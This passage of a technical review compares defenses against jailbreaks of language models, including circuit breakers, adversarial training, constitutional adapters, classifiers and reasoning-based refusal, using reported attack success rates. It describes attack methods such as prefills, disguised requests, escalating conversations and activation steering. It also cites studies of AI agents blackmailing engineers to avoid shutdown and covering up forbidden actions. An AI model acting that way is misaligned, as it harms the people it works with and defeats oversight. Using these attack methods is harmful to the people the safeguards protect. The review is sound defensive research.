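Several measurements suggest that coverage is the main problem. Simko and colleagues altered harmful text by capitalizing random letters or translating it into other languages, then compared how far training had moved the model's activations on the altered and original versions. With circuit breakers, activations on the least-affected version moved on average only 0.49 times as far as on the original, measured by angle, even though the meaning was the same.

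If the gap comes from missing training data, adding that data should close it. In *X-Boundary*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) used several methods to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct on multi-turn data. The first attack in the table comes from the same source as their training conversations, and the second is the one Bullwinkel and colleagues used.

| Training with multi-turn data | First attack | Second attack | Safe XSTest prompts refused |
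|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 58.5% | 34.0% | 6.8% |
| SFT | 19.5% | 8.0% | 27.2% |
| DPO | 17.5% | 14.0% | 20.0% |
| Circuit breakers | 16.5% | 10.0% | 23.6% |
| X-Boundary | 16.5% | 10.0% | 8.4% |

All of the methods helped, and they differed much less from one another than from the original model. On this model, at least, the training data seems to have mattered more than the choice between imitation, preference pairs and circuit breaking. But on Qwen2.5-7B, DPO did much worse than circuit breakers, at 38.0% against 15.5% on the first attack. The comparison would be stronger if Lu and colleagues had included circuit breakers trained only on single exchanges.

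The first three methods also made the model refuse many more harmless prompts, which could account for some of their success. X-Boundary, a form of circuit breaking, adds a loss that separates harmful internal states from those produced by borderline but harmless questions. It matched ordinary circuit breakers on both attacks with far less over-refusal, which shows that their level of robustness doesn't require refusing so many harmless prompts.

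A graded test could settle the question more directly. For each request in a fixed set, an experimenter would prepare conversations that approach the harmful answer in small steps, from a blunt request to a very indirect one. The experimenter would run the same conversations on the original model, a model with single-turn circuit breakers and one with multi-turn circuit breakers, and record the step at which each request first succeeded.

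If circuit breakers fail abruptly, the single-turn version should stay far below the original model for several steps, then catch up within one or two more. If the problem is coverage, the single-turn version's curve should approach the original's as the conversations look less like its training data, and multi-turn training should lower it at those same steps. The 54.2% and 64.2% are only the end points of such curves, so they show that the two models finish close together but not how the gap between them changed along the way.

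### Training against disturbed internal states

Latent adversarial training tries to widen coverage without collecting more attacks. During training, an adversary disturbs the model's activations in whatever way makes a harmful answer most likely, and the model learns to give a safe answer despite the disturbance. In the version that *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) describes, the objective is

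$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\|\delta\|_2<6}\ \left[L(x,\delta,y) - L(x,\delta,\tilde{y})\right],$$

where δ is the disturbance, y the safe answer and ỹ the harmful one. L is the model's loss on an answer, which is low when the answer is likely. The adversary chooses δ to make the safe answer unlikely and the harmful one likely, and training then changes the weights θ to do the opposite. The method also combines with circuit breaking: *Deep Ignorance* (2025) uses a version in which adversaries at six layers disturb the activations while circuit-breaker training goes on.

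The limit on δ is a natural horizontal axis for a degradation curve. A model trained against disturbances of size 6 might be safe at 6 and collapse at 7, or it might weaken slowly, much as models with recovery training did beyond the prefill lengths covered in training. Researchers would only need to repeat the attack with larger disturbances to find out. The published comparisons mostly report success at one fixed strength for each attack, so they can show that a method makes the attack less successful at that strength, but not that it makes success rise more gradually as the attack gets stronger.

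*Beyond Surface Alignment* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces DeepRefusal, which uses a simpler disturbance. It removes the refusal direction from the model's activations at random layers and tokens while training the model to refuse anyway. It also trains the model to recover from harmful openings of 20 to 25 tokens. The table gives attack success on Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

| Training | Optimized strings | Requests disguised as code | Prefill |
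|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 24.0% | 87.1% | 86.8% |
| Refusals after harmful openings | 50.0% | 46.7% | 3.0% |
| Circuit breakers | 0.0% | 45.7% | 0.6% |
| Latent adversarial training | 2.0% | 49.2% | 0.0% |
| DeepRefusal | 2.0% | 0.2% | 0.4% |

DeepRefusal's lead doesn't hold across models. On Mistral-7B, requests disguised as code succeeded 73.5% of the time against DeepRefusal but only 15.4% against circuit breakers. DeepRefusal's resistance to prefills came from the harmful openings in its training data. Without them, prefills succeeded 83.7% of the time on Llama-3, so removing the refusal direction during training did little by itself to deepen refusals in the sense of section 2.

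Xie and colleagues also report that circuit breakers cut Llama-3's score on school mathematics from 75.4% to 42.8%. The 42.8% figure is probably a copying error. With circuit breakers, their general-knowledge and mathematics scores for Llama-3 are identical to those for Mistral, and Simko and colleagues measured no loss.

Their most useful experiment varies the strength of the training. The training selects each layer with probability p, then removes the refusal direction at each token in a selected layer with probability p. On average, it therefore removes the direction at a fraction p² of all layer and token positions. The attacks below remove either the original model's refusal direction, which is the one removed during training, or the trained model's refusal direction.

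| p | Share of places affected in training | Success, original direction removed | Success, new direction removed | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 76.6% | 77.7% | 20.0% |
| 0.1 | 1% | 56.6% | 79.7% | 22.0% |
| 0.3 | 9% | 11.1% | 73.5% | 23.5% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 0.4% | 3.3% | 28.5% |
| 0.7 | 49% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 40.5% |
| 1 | 100% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 49.5% |

At p = 0.3, the model had learned to refuse without the direction that training kept removing, but it had come to rely on a second direction, and an attack that removed that one still succeeded on nearly three quarters of requests. This weakness almost disappeared between p = 0.3 and p = 0.5. Protection against the first attack therefore grew fairly steadily with training strength, while protection against a closely related attack appeared abruptly. These results vary the training strength and hold the attack fixed, so they don't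 show how abruptly any one model would fail. They do show that a model can look safe against the attack it was trained on well before it is safe against similar ones. Over-refusal kept rising with training strength after the attacks had stopped working.

### Breadth of training and the strength of the adversary

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* that these adversaries are too narrow. A disturbance that targets one fixed harmful answer, or that only removes the refusal direction, tends to make the model fail the same way each time, usually by complying directly. Their own adversary learns many disturbances at an early layer, optimized to cause changes at a later layer that are large and different from one another.

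The reward is the nuclear norm of a matrix whose columns are those changes. For two changes of length 1, the nuclear norm is about 1.41 if they are identical and 2 if they are at right angles, so the adversary earns more by finding a second way to make the model fail than by repeating the first. The resulting answers included plain compliance, role play, code and other languages.

Chen and colleagues scored answers with StrongREJECT on a scale from 0 to 100. Under an attack that disguises requests as code, the original Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 22.3, compared with 19.2 after latent adversarial training, 19.1 after DeepRefusal and 8.3 after training with the broader adversary. In Xie and colleagues' test, DeepRefusal almost completely stopped a different code-based attack on the same model, so a defense that stops one attack may not stop another of the same general type. The broader method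 also caused less over-refusal on Llama-3 (19.5%, compared with 32.3% for DeepRefusal and 38.4% for latent adversarial training).

In another experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, the 64 most dissimilar disturbances protected the model as well as all 512, and both did better than a single one. Chen and colleagues conclude that the variety of disturbances matters and the number doesn't. This conclusion goes a little too far, because they didn't test 64 similar disturbances, but it agrees with the multi-turn results and with the category experiment in the original circuit-breaker paper.

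Triplet-based training changes the loss instead. Simko and colleagues point out that the circuit-breaker loss pushes harmful states away from where they were without saying where they should go. It doesn't draw them together, and it doesn't keep them apart from ordinary states. Their loss for a harmful example is

$$\max\left(0,\ d(h',\bar{h}') - d(h',h) + m\right),$$

where d is a distance, h and h′ are the old and new states, and h̄′ is the average of the new harmful states. The loss reaches zero once the new state is closer to that average than to its old position by a margin m. A matching loss keeps ordinary states near their old positions and away from the harmful average.

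In the embedding test described above, triplet training lowered the attack success rate on Llama-3 from 29.3% with circuit breakers to 12.2% by StrongREJECT's count, and to 4.9% when an adversary also disturbed the activations during training. By HarmBench's count, the rates were still 65.9% without the adversary and 75.6% with it. Triplet training's results also varied less across the attack's six settings, and it moved altered versions of harmful text almost as far as the originals more consistently than circuit breakers did (0.66, or 0.70 with the adversary, against 0.49). This is the best evidence of wider coverage for any of these methods, although it comes from one model, and Mistral remained more vulnerable.

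A more recent method is meant to make the model's answers useless when an attack succeeds. In *Training with Honeypots*, Simko, Pandey and colleagues (2026) wrote answers that look harmful but contain no workable instructions, and trained models to prefer these to real harmful answers while still penalizing both. Under an embedding attack on Qwen-3 8B, adding this training to circuit breakers cut the attack's success rate from 50.0% to 14.6% according to HarmBench's classifier, but raised it from 73.2% to 95.1% according to another classifier, WildGuard. Against an attacker that learned from its earlier attempts, circuit breakers protected models much less than in the original tests. Adding honeypots improved this protection on Qwen-3 but weakened it on Llama-3.

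## Constitutional methods: training on principles and filtering by them

Circuit breakers and similar methods work best on attacks that resemble the harmful text used in training, so developers have to keep collecting examples of harm. A constitution, or written set of principles, might cover more, since one principle can apply to requests nobody anticipated. Developers use constitutions in three ways. In AI feedback, a model rates answers against the principles, and developers use the ratings to train the assistant. In document training, the assistant learns from texts that explain the principles or show characters acting on them. In filtering, a separate classifier trained on the principles monitors the conversation and blocks harmful content. Only the first two change the assistant itself, by changing what it tends to write.

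The constitutions also differ. Bai and colleagues (2022) used around ten short principles. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and character Anthropic wants its assistant to have in about 29,000 words. A filter's constitution is closer to a list of permitted and forbidden topics, such as high-school chemistry (permitted) and the production of restricted chemicals (forbidden).

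### AI feedback leaves the training objective alone

Bai and colleagues changed who judges the answers but kept RLHF's way of scoring them. Young's argument for why this kind of training concentrates on the first tokens applies no matter who assigns the score. Reinforcement learning also did not change the exponent in the many-shot power law. A different judge could raise the starting level of resistance, for instance by scoring more kinds of request consistently, but there is little reason to expect it to turn an abrupt failure into a gradual one.

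This is an inference, and a direct test would be simple to design. Researchers would train two copies of one model on the same prompts, using human preferences for one and a model's judgments for the other, then attack both at increasing strength. None of the experiments described below does this.

### Examples of good behavior and reasons for it

Document training and explanations change the training data much more. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested both on fictional dilemmas in which an AI agent can reach its goal, or avoid being shut down, by doing something plainly wrong, such as blackmailing an engineer, and measured how often the model did so. The experiment did not use attacks of increasing strength, so it gives no degradation curve, but it does test how far the training generalizes beyond its examples.

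| Further training of Claude Sonnet 4 | Size in tokens | Misaligned acts |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which it also tends to give ethical reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | 1% or less |

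Training on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting almost the same temptation removed only a third of the misbehavior. To get examples that included reasons, the researchers added a system prompt instruction encouraging ethical reflection, collected the answers, and deleted the instruction before training. Extended thinking was off, so the reasons appeared in the visible answers.

The advice data looked least like the test, because a human faced the dilemma and the assistant only discussed it. In the last step of preparing the data, Claude rewrote each answer with the relevant part of the constitution in view. When Kutasov and colleagues skipped this step, the rate of misaligned acts was 19%, so nearly all of the benefit depended on the rewriting. But the rewriting probably improved the answers in several ways, so the benefit can't all be attributed to the principles.

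Training on dilemmas similar to those in the test lowered the test score but did not improve results on a separate automated audit of misaligned behavior, where the advice-trained model did best. Anthropic had trained two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on such dilemmas. Sonnet 4.5 almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on such dilemmas. Training on dilemmas like the test's can therefore stop the test from detecting misalignment that is still there.

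Kutasov and colleagues also trained a base model on generated documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. Training on a large set of both reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. The advantage persisted through later reinforcement learning on harmlessness tasks. This matters because developers usually apply reinforcement learning last, and in the open Tulu models later training stages had removed part of the earlier protection.

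They found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. This suggests that its good behavior was partly tied to a particular character, and an attacker who persuades the model to play a different one might get around that behavior.

Seven months later, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. He also reported that Claude and other systems had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Both accounts come from Anthropic and are compatible, since training on similar dilemmas is an example of poor generalization. But Lindsey's assessment is a reason not to generalize from a near-zero rate on three fictional scenarios.

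### A constitution in a removable adapter

Lowet and Kurzeja (2026), in *Constitutional Adapters*, asked whether the same kind of data also protects against jailbreaks. They had first trained on blocked harmful requests and successful jailbreaks, which generalized poorly to new jailbreaks. So they had Claude Opus 5 write about 18,000 documents based on Claude's constitution, mostly stories, with some conversations in which an assistant gives advice. This new training set contained no harmful requests.

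They trained a small add-on to the model instead of the whole model. A low-rank adapter leaves a weight matrix W fixed and learns two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to it. In the main model, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-4B, each adapted matrix has about 10.5 million entries, and the adapter for it has 26,624. The researchers trained a second adapter on documents of similar form about careful everyday work, such as cooking and gardening, and subtracted it:

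$$W' = W + \alpha\,(B_C A_C - B_K A_K).$$

C is the constitutional adapter and K is the control. α sets the strength, and anyone running the model can change it between conversations. The subtraction should cancel whatever both adapters learned from their documents, such as style. Lowet and Kurzeja trained these adapters on the base model and then attached them to the finished assistant without further training.

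The table gives attack success on Qwen3.5-4B, calculated from the reported changes. Results for the adapters are averages over three training runs. A judge counted an attack as successful only if the answer was harmful, specific and convincing.

| Defense | Four fixed jailbreaks | 75 random variations | Prompts refined by another model | Gradually escalating conversations | Conversations through related topics |
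|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | 76% | 44% | 99% | 95% |
| Summary of the constitution in the system prompt | 12% | 32% | 19% | 99% | 92% |
| Refusal direction added | 11% | 24% | 4% | 91% | 88% |
| Control adapter | 48% | 91% | 99% | 98% | 89% |
| Constitutional adapter | 3% | 26% | 19% | 89% | 77% |
| Constitutional minus control | 4% | 13% | 3% | 75% | 59% |

Over several turns, the subtracted adapter did far better than the other defenses, which barely helped, but most requests still succeeded against it. The control adapter weakened the model against three of the five kinds of attack, much as harmless fine-tuning weakened Llama-2 in Qi and colleagues' experiments. Applying the control adapter in reverse also weakened the model, so the subtraction can't be working merely by undoing something harmful.

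Some of the protection may come from over-refusal. The three runs, which differed only in their random seed, raised the refusal score on XSTest's safe prompts from 5% to about 12%, 21% and 40%. The run that refused most was also the most resistant to escalating conversations. The paper describes the damage to coding as moderate, but in its results the subtracted adapter cut the share of programming tasks solved from 46% to about 25%. An alternative version, which adds learned directions to the activations, reduced that share only to 38%, but its resistance to escalating conversations varied even more between runs. The effects on three other model families were generally similar, though smaller and less consistent.

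### Defenses at a distance, and defenses turned up

One of Lowet and Kurzeja's experiments does vary the attack gradually. They inserted up to 65,536 tokens of a 1908 book about horses before a fixed jailbreak. The undefended model's attack success rate changed little at first, from 55% without the book to 54% at 32,768 tokens, then rose to 64% at the full length. Instructions in the system prompt protected the model well when the padding was short, but their effect shrank as the padding grew, until the model did worse with them than without them. The adapters remained effective throughout.

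The likely reason is that a system prompt sits at one place in the text, and the model attends to it less as the conversation gets longer, whereas an adapter acts on every token. Adding the refusal direction at every token also held up, even though this method uses no constitution. The slope therefore seems to have depended on where the defense was applied, regardless of the principles it contained. But the content of the defense seems to matter in the conversational attacks, where the refusal direction was applied just as widely and helped much less.

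Lowet and Kurzeja also ran the adapters at strengths from 0.5 to 1.25 and plotted defense against compliance with harmless requests. The trade-off was smooth, and the model did not suddenly become safe or useless at any strength. Against conversations, the subtracted weight adapter gave more protection than the refusal direction for the same drop in compliance with harmless requests at every strength tested. The version that acts on activations outperformed the refusal direction in this way only at strengths of 1 or more, where it refused more harmless requests.

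A company could use such a control to make a model more cautious with a user who keeps trying jailbreaks. But these curves vary the strength of the defense while the attacks stay fixed, so they don't show whether the model fails gradually as an attack gets stronger. They are also based only on users' prompts. The experiments didn't include attackers who can optimize against the adapter or a comparison with constitutional training of the full model.

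### Training on traits without naming harms

Le, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Personality Alignment*, went further in excluding harmful material from training. They trained a model on 66 statements from personality research, teaching it to agree with 45 about traits such as cooperation and following rules, and to disagree with 21 about traits such as malice. During training, an adversary disturbed the model's activations to push it toward the wrong reply, as in the latent adversarial training described in section 7.

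On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, training cut the success rate of optimized strings from 27% to 0%, and that of one attack in which another model rewrites the prompt from 25% to 3%. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the same training barely helped, lowering the rates from 40% to 34% and from 15% to 11%. When Le and colleagues reversed the targets on Llama 3, so that the model agreed with the bad traits, optimized strings succeeded 20% of the time. A different rewriting attack succeeded 38% of the time, up from 26% without any of this training. The procedure was the same, so the traits themselves must have contributed to the protection.

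The trained Llama 3 still answered ordinary harmless requests, but it refused 97.3% of the prompts in OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless requests that look toxic. That is only slightly below the 99.6% refused after ordinary latent adversarial training, yet Le and colleagues cite the difference as evidence of good calibration. The personality training may have taught Llama 3 to avoid anything that sounds bad, which would also lower attack success. Le and colleagues ran each attack at only one strength, so their results don't show whether the model's safety behavior fails gradually or abruptly as attacks get stronger.

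### Filters trained from a constitution

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, added filters around an assistant without changing the assistant itself. They wrote rules on permitted and forbidden content, mainly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They then used a model without safety training to generate harmful and harmless requests with matching answers, and added translations, paraphrases and known kinds of jailbreak. They trained two classifiers on this data, one to read the user's input and one to read the assistant's output.

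After every token, the output classifier estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and it stops the answer if the estimate passes a threshold. Unlike a shallow refusal, this check continues past the first few tokens, so an attacker who gets the assistant to start a harmful answer still has to get the rest of it past the classifier.

On automated tests, the assistant alone refused 14% of jailbreak attempts, while the filtered system refused more than 95%. The filters refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary traffic and increased compute use by 23.7%. In a separate test, 405 invited participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more looking for a universal jailbreak, meaning one method that works on most questions in a field. None of them got the system to answer all ten target questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. However, they were testing an earlier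 prototype, which refused far more harmless requests than the later system with the 0.38% figure.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found that this design was vulnerable to attacks that scattered a request through harmless material and to attacks that disguised the answer so that it looked innocent without the question. Their replacement reads each answer together with the request. The final version first checks every conversation with a linear probe on the assistant's activations, then sends about 5.5% of conversations to a classifier that uses more compute.

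Training such a probe is awkward because each label applies to a whole conversation, and a harmful one may start harmlessly. Cunningham and colleagues handle this by weighting the loss at token t by

$$w_t = \frac{e^{z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{s} e^{z_s/\tau}},$$

where z is the probe's score, smoothed over 16 tokens, and τ is 1. If the scores at three positions are −3, −3 and 3, the third gets about 99.5% of the weight. The probe can then treat the harmless start as harmless without penalty. In a conversation labeled harmless, the same weighting punishes any confident alarm heavily. On about 7,000 recorded jailbreak attempts, the probe reduced attack success to roughly 1.4%. This agrees with Zhang and colleagues' finding that a model's activations still reveal harm after it has stopped refusing.

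### How a filter changes the curve of the whole system

An attack on a filtered system has to make the assistant answer and also get that answer past the filter. At attack strength s,

$$\text{ASR}_{system}(s) = \text{ASR}_{model}(s)\times \text{miss}(s),$$

where miss(s) is the share of the model's harmful answers that the filter lets through. The figures below are invented.

| Attack strength | Model alone | System, filter always misses 5% | System, filter misses 5%, 5%, 5%, 50%, 100% |
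|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 2 | 30% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 3 | 60% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 4 | 80% | 4.0% | 40% |
| 5 | 90% | 4.5% | 90% |

If the filter's miss rate is constant, attacks on the whole system never reach a 10% success rate, so a tester would see almost no failure even though the assistant's own refusals had failed. If stronger attacks also defeat the filter, the system fails within two steps, while the assistant weakens over four. Testing the whole system therefore can't show how the assistant's own refusals fail.

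If a filter misses 5% of attacks, at a constant rate and independently on each try, it cuts the attacker's chance of success per try to a twentieth. The attacker needs about 20 times as many tries, but the curve of success against number of tries keeps its shape on a logarithmic axis, as it did with better refusal training in section 1.

Disguising a question to get past a filter can also make the model's answer worse. Cunningham and colleagues applied two disguising methods to difficult but harmless science questions, and Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other. A filter can therefore make even a successful attack less useful, though how much depends on the method.

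### Expert hours as a measure of strength

Cunningham and colleagues paid testers to attack four successive systems. They counted an attack method as a high-risk vulnerability if it got a system to answer more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
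|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| Request and answer read together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Cheap filter, then a stronger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

On the first system, testers found four methods that got all eight questions answered in that detail, after an average of 27 hours each. On the second, they found one, after 100 hours. On the last, they found none in an estimated 1,736 hours, and only one high-risk vulnerability, which they found after 30 hours.

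The final system's computing overhead is only 3.5% of the first one's, but the evidence that it is also more robust is weak. If its true vulnerability rate were the same as the third system's, testers would have found one vulnerability or none about half the time. The assistants behind the filters and some of the target questions and payments also changed.

Paid testers had found no universal jailbreaks for the third system either. According to a footnote in the paper, experts outside the paid program did find some, with substantial effort and automated tools. The UK AI Security Institute was one of the outside groups that tested versions of the system.

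Hours of expert work would be a useful horizontal axis for a degradation curve because they apply to every kind of attack. So far there are only a handful of data points, and those depend on who was attacking and what tools they had. The measurements also apply only while the company controls access, because anyone who obtains the assistant's weights can run it without the filters and face only its own refusals.

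## Models that reason before answering: where refusal is lost

The filters described above check an assistant's answers from outside. Reasoning models can do some of that checking themselves, because they write out a line of thought before they answer. Their first tokens belong to this reasoning. A marker then closes it, and the answer may begin hundreds of tokens after the request. If x is the request, r the reasoning and a the answer, then

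$$P(a|x) = \sum_r P(r|x)\,P(a|x,r).$$

An attack can make a model's reasoning less likely to favor refusal, or it can make the model more likely to give a harmful answer even when its reasoning favors refusal. In a hypothetical model, the reasoning favors refusal 95% of the time. The model gives a harmful answer in 1% of those cases and 90% of the others, so the attack success rate is about 5.5%. If the 1% rises to 30% and the reasoning doesn't change, the attack success rate rises to 33%.

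### Teaching a model to reason about a policy

OpenAI announced deliberative alignment in December 2024 as the safety training for its o-series reasoning models. Starting with a model trained only to be helpful, OpenAI put the relevant part of its safety policy in the system prompt and collected the model's reasoning and answers. It then removed the policy from the prompts and used the rest for SFT, so the model learned both what the policy contains and how to apply it. Reinforcement learning followed, with a reward model that had access to the policy. By contrast, in RLHF and the 2022 constitutional method, the written rules only help to produce training labels and are never shown to the model.

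In OpenAI's example, a user disguises a request with a simple cipher. The model decodes it in its reasoning, identifies the trick and refuses. It has written an analysis of the request before the first word of its answer, which an ordinary chat model doesn't do. OpenAI reported that o1 resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro while refusing fewer safe prompts, but it didn't publish how often attacks succeeded as their strength increased.

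Open versions followed, including SafeChain and STAR-1, two datasets of reasoned refusals for SFT. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) lists both and mentions a finding that simple reasoning in the training data can work about as well as elaborate reasoning.

Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, used reasoning from larger models to train six small instruction-tuned models. Stronger teacher models did not reliably produce safer students. When the researchers sampled eight answers to each harmful request, many requests that had drawn an unsafe answer on a single try got safe answers more than half of the time. Attackers can still exploit such a request by repeating it. If 30% of its answers are unsafe, an attacker who tries eight times has a 94% chance of getting at least one unsafe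 answer.

On unsafe answers, the student's predictions and activations were also closer to those of the instruction-tuned model it had started from. Sampling eight answers and picking the one whose activations were least similar to that model's cut attack success by an average of 28% to 35% on three benchmarks, compared with taking a single sample. After reinforcement learning, the reduction was 22% to 48%. After SFT, this method also lowered scores by about 8% on mathematics and 11% on general knowledge, more than the "minimal loss" the paper claims. Training on reasoning seems to have added a new way of responding without fully removing the old one.

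### The refusal cliff

Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, looked for the point at which a reasoning model stops heading toward a refusal. They trained a linear probe on the model's last-layer activations h at the end of its reasoning, using harmful requests that it had refused and harmless ones that it had answered. The probe's output is a refusal score,

$$P(\text{refusal}\,|\,h_j) = \sigma(W^T h_j + b),$$

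which they then computed at every position j, from the start of the prompt to the end of the reasoning. The probe was more than 95% accurate on held-out examples.

In models that did badly on safety tests, the score rose gradually, plateaued for most of the reasoning, and collapsed over the last few tokens. Those tokens are the fixed text that closes the reasoning, so they are nearly the same whatever the request. On the plateau, the score was about as high as in better-aligned models of the same family. Models that did well on the tests had little or no drop at the end, and in some of them the score rose there.

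The end of this curve is more reliable than the middle, because Yin and colleagues trained the probe only on the final position. The refusals in its training data also all came from harmful requests, so a high score in the middle of the reasoning may partly reflect the topic. The score can't depend only on the topic, because it falls at the end while the topic stays the same. The plateau is therefore good evidence that the model recognizes harm, but weaker evidence that it intends to refuse.

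To find the cause of the drop, Yin and colleagues tested each attention head at the cliff by setting the outputs of the other heads in its layer to zero and applying the probe to what remained. Most heads had little effect on the probe's score, but a few, mainly in the deeper layers, strongly lowered it. Disabling 3% of the heads brought attack success below 10%, which shows that these heads affect the model's behavior as well as the probe's score. Yin and colleagues caution that such edits can damage other abilities and that models can partly compensate for a missing component.

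They propose using the cliff to choose training data instead. For each harmful request, they subtracted the final refusal score from the plateau score and kept the requests with the largest drops. They then used these requests to train the versions of Llama and Qwen that DeepSeek had taught to imitate R1.

| Training examples | JailbreakBench attack success, Llama 8B / Qwen 7B | WildJailbreak attack success, Llama 8B / Qwen 7B |
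|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0% / 31.2% | 19.0% / 38.0% |
| All 40,000 | 2.5% / 1.0% | 2.0% / 1.0% |
| About 5,600 chosen by a language model | 4.0% / 1.5% | 6.5% / 1.8% |
| 700 with the largest cliffs | 5.0% / 3.0% | 6.0% / 6.0% |

Yin and colleagues got most of the benefit from 700 examples, but they didn't compare these with 700 chosen at random. Another study, described below, used a random 500 examples and got results close to those from its full 80,000, so the small number needed may have little to do with the cliff. Yin and colleagues also measured general ability but not over-refusal, and over-refusal could account for part of the improvement from either training or silencing heads.

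### What the cliff does to the shallow-alignment claim

The cliff comes directly before the first token of the answer, the position that Qi and colleagues found decisive in ordinary chat models. In both cases, the decision is concentrated where the answer begins. But the cliff contradicts a literal reading of the claim that brittleness lies in the first output tokens, since by then the model may have written hundreds of tokens with a high refusal score. The explanations in section 3 for why training concentrates on opening tokens don't cover this case, because they treat the output as a single answer.

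The cliff may also explain why inserting a new start-of-turn marker did much less to restore refusal in DeepSeek's R1-trained Qwen model (section 2). Yin and colleagues found a cliff in a model of that kind. If the transition to the answer suppresses refusal there, a new marker at the start of the turn would do little to help the model refuse.

The horizontal axis of Yin and colleagues' curve, however, is position in the text, and the attack stays the same throughout, so the curve is not a degradation curve. Attack success could still rise gradually even if every successful request showed a sudden cliff, for the reason given in section 5.

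### Steering a model that has already reasoned

In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) tested how much of a refusal depends on the written reasoning. They used 100 JailbreakBench requests that the R1-trained Llama 8B model refused. They pushed the model's activations away from refusal along a single direction, as Arditi and colleagues had done with ordinary chat models, and varied what happened to the reasoning.

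| Activations steered | Reasoning | Requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| No | Original | 0% |
| Yes | Original, held fixed | 39–43% |
| Yes | Removed | 70% |
| Yes | Written again under steering | 94% |
| No | Taken from the steered run | 48% |

The model resisted steering in more than half of the cases when its original reasoning was kept in place. The last row shows that altering the reasoning alone can produce harmful compliance. Refusal therefore depends partly on the activations and partly on the written reasoning.

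The 70% is harder to interpret because the reported results don't include how often the model complied with its reasoning removed but without steering. Removing the reasoning might have weakened refusals by itself. That seems unlikely, because Yin and colleagues found that cutting the reasoning short increased refusals in similar models, but that comparison would have settled it. The 0% baseline is also specific to this setup, since Yin and colleagues measured a 32.0% attack success rate for the same model on the same benchmark.

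Written reasoning made refusal harder to shift only when the reasoning was already finished, which also limits the protection in practice. Someone who can steer a model's activations can usually do so while it reasons, and steering then succeeded 94% of the time.

### Four ways to train a small model

*Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (Kim, Tajwar et al., 2025) offers the most direct comparison of training methods for reasoning models. Its method, TARS, starts with light SFT of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on about 3,600 reasoned answers from DeepSeek-R1, so that the model learns the format without settling into one way of reasoning. TARS then trains the model with reinforcement learning on 2,000 prompts. The reward is a safety score for harmful prompts and a helpfulness score for harmless ones, and it drops to zero if the model breaks the reasoning format.

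When the researchers rewarded safety on harmful prompts alone, the model's reasoning became shorter and it began to refuse harmless requests. A short refusal earned full reward, so the reward did not encourage reasoning. Adding harmless and ambiguous prompts restored longer reasoning.

The TARS paper compared its method with further SFT on reasoned answers, with a form of DPO that includes an SFT term, and with reinforcement learning that used the same rewards but no reasoning. It trained models with each method at five proportions of harmful prompts and plotted their resistance to four attacks against their compliance with XSTest's safe prompts. TARS had the best trade-off. Reinforcement learning without reasoning did better overall than SFT with reasoning, and changing the proportion of harmful prompts hardly affected the SFT and DPO models. In this experiment, learning from the model's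 own scored answers mattered at least as much as having it reason.

Kim and colleagues also retrained circuit breakers on Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, leaving out XSTest, which had been in the original training data. The Llama version did slightly worse than TARS on the trade-off. The Mistral version often answered harmless prompts with gibberish, which counted as refusal. These models were about five times as large as the TARS model and had a different starting point, so the comparison is better evidence about the finished systems than about the methods.

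The results for two of the attacks show how the reasoning fails. Both models here were trained on equal shares of harmful and harmless prompts.

| Attack | Training | Reasoning format intact | Attack success when intact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimized strings | TARS | 68.7% | 7.2% |
| Optimized strings | SFT with reasoning | 91.9% | 17.3% |
| Prompts rewritten by another model | TARS | 99.9% | 5.6% |
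| Prompts rewritten by another model | SFT with reasoning | 94.8% | 27.0% |

Optimized strings broke the format of nearly a third of the TARS model's responses. Attack success rose from 7.2% to 16.2% in those responses, so losing the reasoning more than doubled the failure rate, but refusals did not collapse. Across all responses, attack success was about 10% for TARS and 18% for SFT. Some responses scored as safe contained a harmful answer where the reasoning should have been, followed by a safe one, because Kim and colleagues scored only the text after the reasoning. That is reasonable if users can't see the rest.

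### Drafting an answer and then checking it

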